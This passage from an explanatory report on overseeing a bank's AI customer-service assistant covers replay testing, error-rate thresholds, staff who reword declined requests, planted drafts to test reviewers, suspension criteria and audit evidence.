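To improve the instructions for that last choice, the researchers used 200 recorded conversations and kept everything else fixed, including the ten best-matching help articles and the grader. They examined the cases each revision fixed or broke. After three rounds, the share of conversations in which every turn was correct rose from 79.0% to 83.5%. Because the same conversations guided the revisions, the improvement on new ones could be smaller.

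Wu and colleagues then used failures found in replay to train the model that makes the final choice. Of the 117 corrections, 53 replaced a wrong answer with a clarifying question, 26 replaced an unnecessary question with an answer, and 38 replaced one answer with a better one. On 200 other conversations kept out of training, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 90.5%. That is only eight more conversations handled correctly, and the researchers do not claim the difference is statistically significant.

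After launch, reviewers graded 1,508 conversations handled by the new agent and 1,508 by the older system. They rated 89.52% of the new agent's conversations correct, compared with 79.00% of the older system's. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but customers reached the two systems by different routes and may have asked different questions. Neither figure separates answers from clarifying questions and handovers, so a bank cannot calculate selective risk or a decline rate from them.

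The platform also has staff label cases when they take over from the agent. They see the articles the agent considered and mark the one that would have solved the problem. If the right article was on the list but ranked too low, the search ranking needs improvement. If no article covers the question, someone has to write one. Staff also see the agent's attempted reply, which could influence their judgement, so these labels are better for finding faults than for estimating an error rate.

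*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes replaying recorded cases with a different model and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions. *Chronicle* turns incidents into permanent tests by running new code at chosen steps and replaying the rest from the record. On six recorded failures, its tests rejected every unfixed version and accepted the fixed ones. But recorded evidence cannot show whether a new model would search for different documents, or how a customer would respond to a different question. The bank has to test those on a live system with a small share of requests.

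### Staff who reword requests and reviewers who approve by habit

Staff may reword a declined request until the assistant answers. This helps if they add a missing fact, such as which mortgage the customer means. If they only change the phrasing, they may get the unreliable answer that the threshold was meant to stop.

In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the assistant declines 200 and would have answered 140 of those wrongly. Suppose staff reword 80 typical declined requests without adding any facts, and the assistant then gives the answers it had withheld. About 56 of those answers will be wrong. Selective risk rises from 2% to 8.2%, but the share of requests that end in a decline falls from 20% to 12%, which a manager could mistake for an improvement.

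The bank can look for similar requests from the same employee about the same customer within, say, half an hour. If the second request contains no new fact, the system should treat it the same way as the first and offer a handover. Staff may be rewording requests because handovers are slow, so the bank should check the handover queue before blaming them.

Habitual approval is harder to detect, since a reviewer who approves everything may be receiving good drafts. The bank can test for it by planting drafts it knows are wrong and blocking them from reaching customers. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted drafts, they miss 40% of the errors. At that rate, if 5% of real drafts were wrong, reviewers would approve wrong answers in 2% of all drafts. Shorter review sessions may help, and so may having reviewers look up the figure before they see the draft.

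### When to raise the threshold or suspend the system

Raising the threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to have low scores. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sampled answers are wrong, which exceeds a 1% limit. If 14 of the errors are among the 200 answers with the lowest scores, withholding those 200 leaves six errors in 800, or 0.75%. The bank can raise the threshold and confirm the result on a fresh sample. If only four of the errors are among those 200, the error rate stays at 2%, and the bank should suspend the affected use until it finds the cause.

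| Problem | Warning sign | First response | Raise the threshold or suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many wrong answers | The whole interval lies above the ceiling | Grade a fresh sample and look for a common cause | Raise it if errors have low scores; otherwise suspend the affected use |
| Change in the request mix | The total moves but the rate for each type does not | Adjust staffing or documents | Neither |
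| Late or missing evidence | Complaints about answers that reviewers had passed, or more unresolved cases | Regrade the period and contact affected customers | Suspend that type of question if its source was wrong |
| Silent vendor update | An alarm from the one-token test, or a shift in reply length | Run the fixed set of graded requests | Suspend affected uses if results worsen, then set a new threshold |
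| Rewording by staff | An answer soon after a decline, with no new fact | Link the requests and offer a handover | Suspend repeat attempts if it continues |
| Habitual approval | Very fast approvals and missed planted errors | Retrain reviewers and shorten their sessions | Raise it for drafts that go to review; suspend uses that depend on approval if errors still get through |

Some events justify suspending a use at once, without waiting for a sample, such as a disclosure of confidential information, a severe error above its agreed limit, or a fault that stops the log from recording answers. The bank should also suspend the use if handovers stop reaching staff, because disputes and complaints would then go unanswered. Raising the threshold would leave more of them unanswered.

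Suspending the assistant also requires a plan for who will handle its requests. If it receives 10,000 requests a month and declines 2,000, which go to staff, turning it off gives staff five times as many cases. They may be able to take on the mortgage questions even if they couldn't take on everything. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that banks may document and test how they would suspend and recover their more consequential systems.

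### What outsiders and auditors can verify

| Who checks | What they could verify | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | The log is complete, samples are random and staff act when a limit is broken | Request counts from the chat platform, the sampling code, reviewers' instructions and records of threshold changes |
| Bank examiner | The bank can explain its limits, follows them and meets its legal duties after a decline | Limits dated before the results, audit reports, incident records and response times for disputes and complaints |
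| Outside assessor | Independent graders get similar rates of wrong answers and unnecessary declines | A sample the assessor draws, with documents and withheld drafts, and permission to test the live system |

An internal auditor can judge whether the bank's checks are rigorous without grading every case again. SR 26-2 generally gives internal audit this role, and although it excludes language models, its division of work is useful here. If the chat platform recorded 10,000 requests but the log holds 9,400, the auditor should find the missing 600 before relying on any rate calculated from the log.

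An examiner can establish that a bank broke its own 1% ceiling, but has no official decline rate to compare that ceiling with. The bank's written reasons for the ceiling therefore matter as much as whether it stayed under it.

An outside assessor should draw the sample, because a bank could otherwise leave out difficult cases. The bank can deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log with a third party, so that any later edit to it would be detectable. The assessor will need safeguards for customers' data.

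A bank's log is not enough to confirm that a vendor's model stayed the same. That requires test results from before and after the period in question, or records from the vendor. A bank can ask for notice of changes and access to those records when it negotiates the contract.
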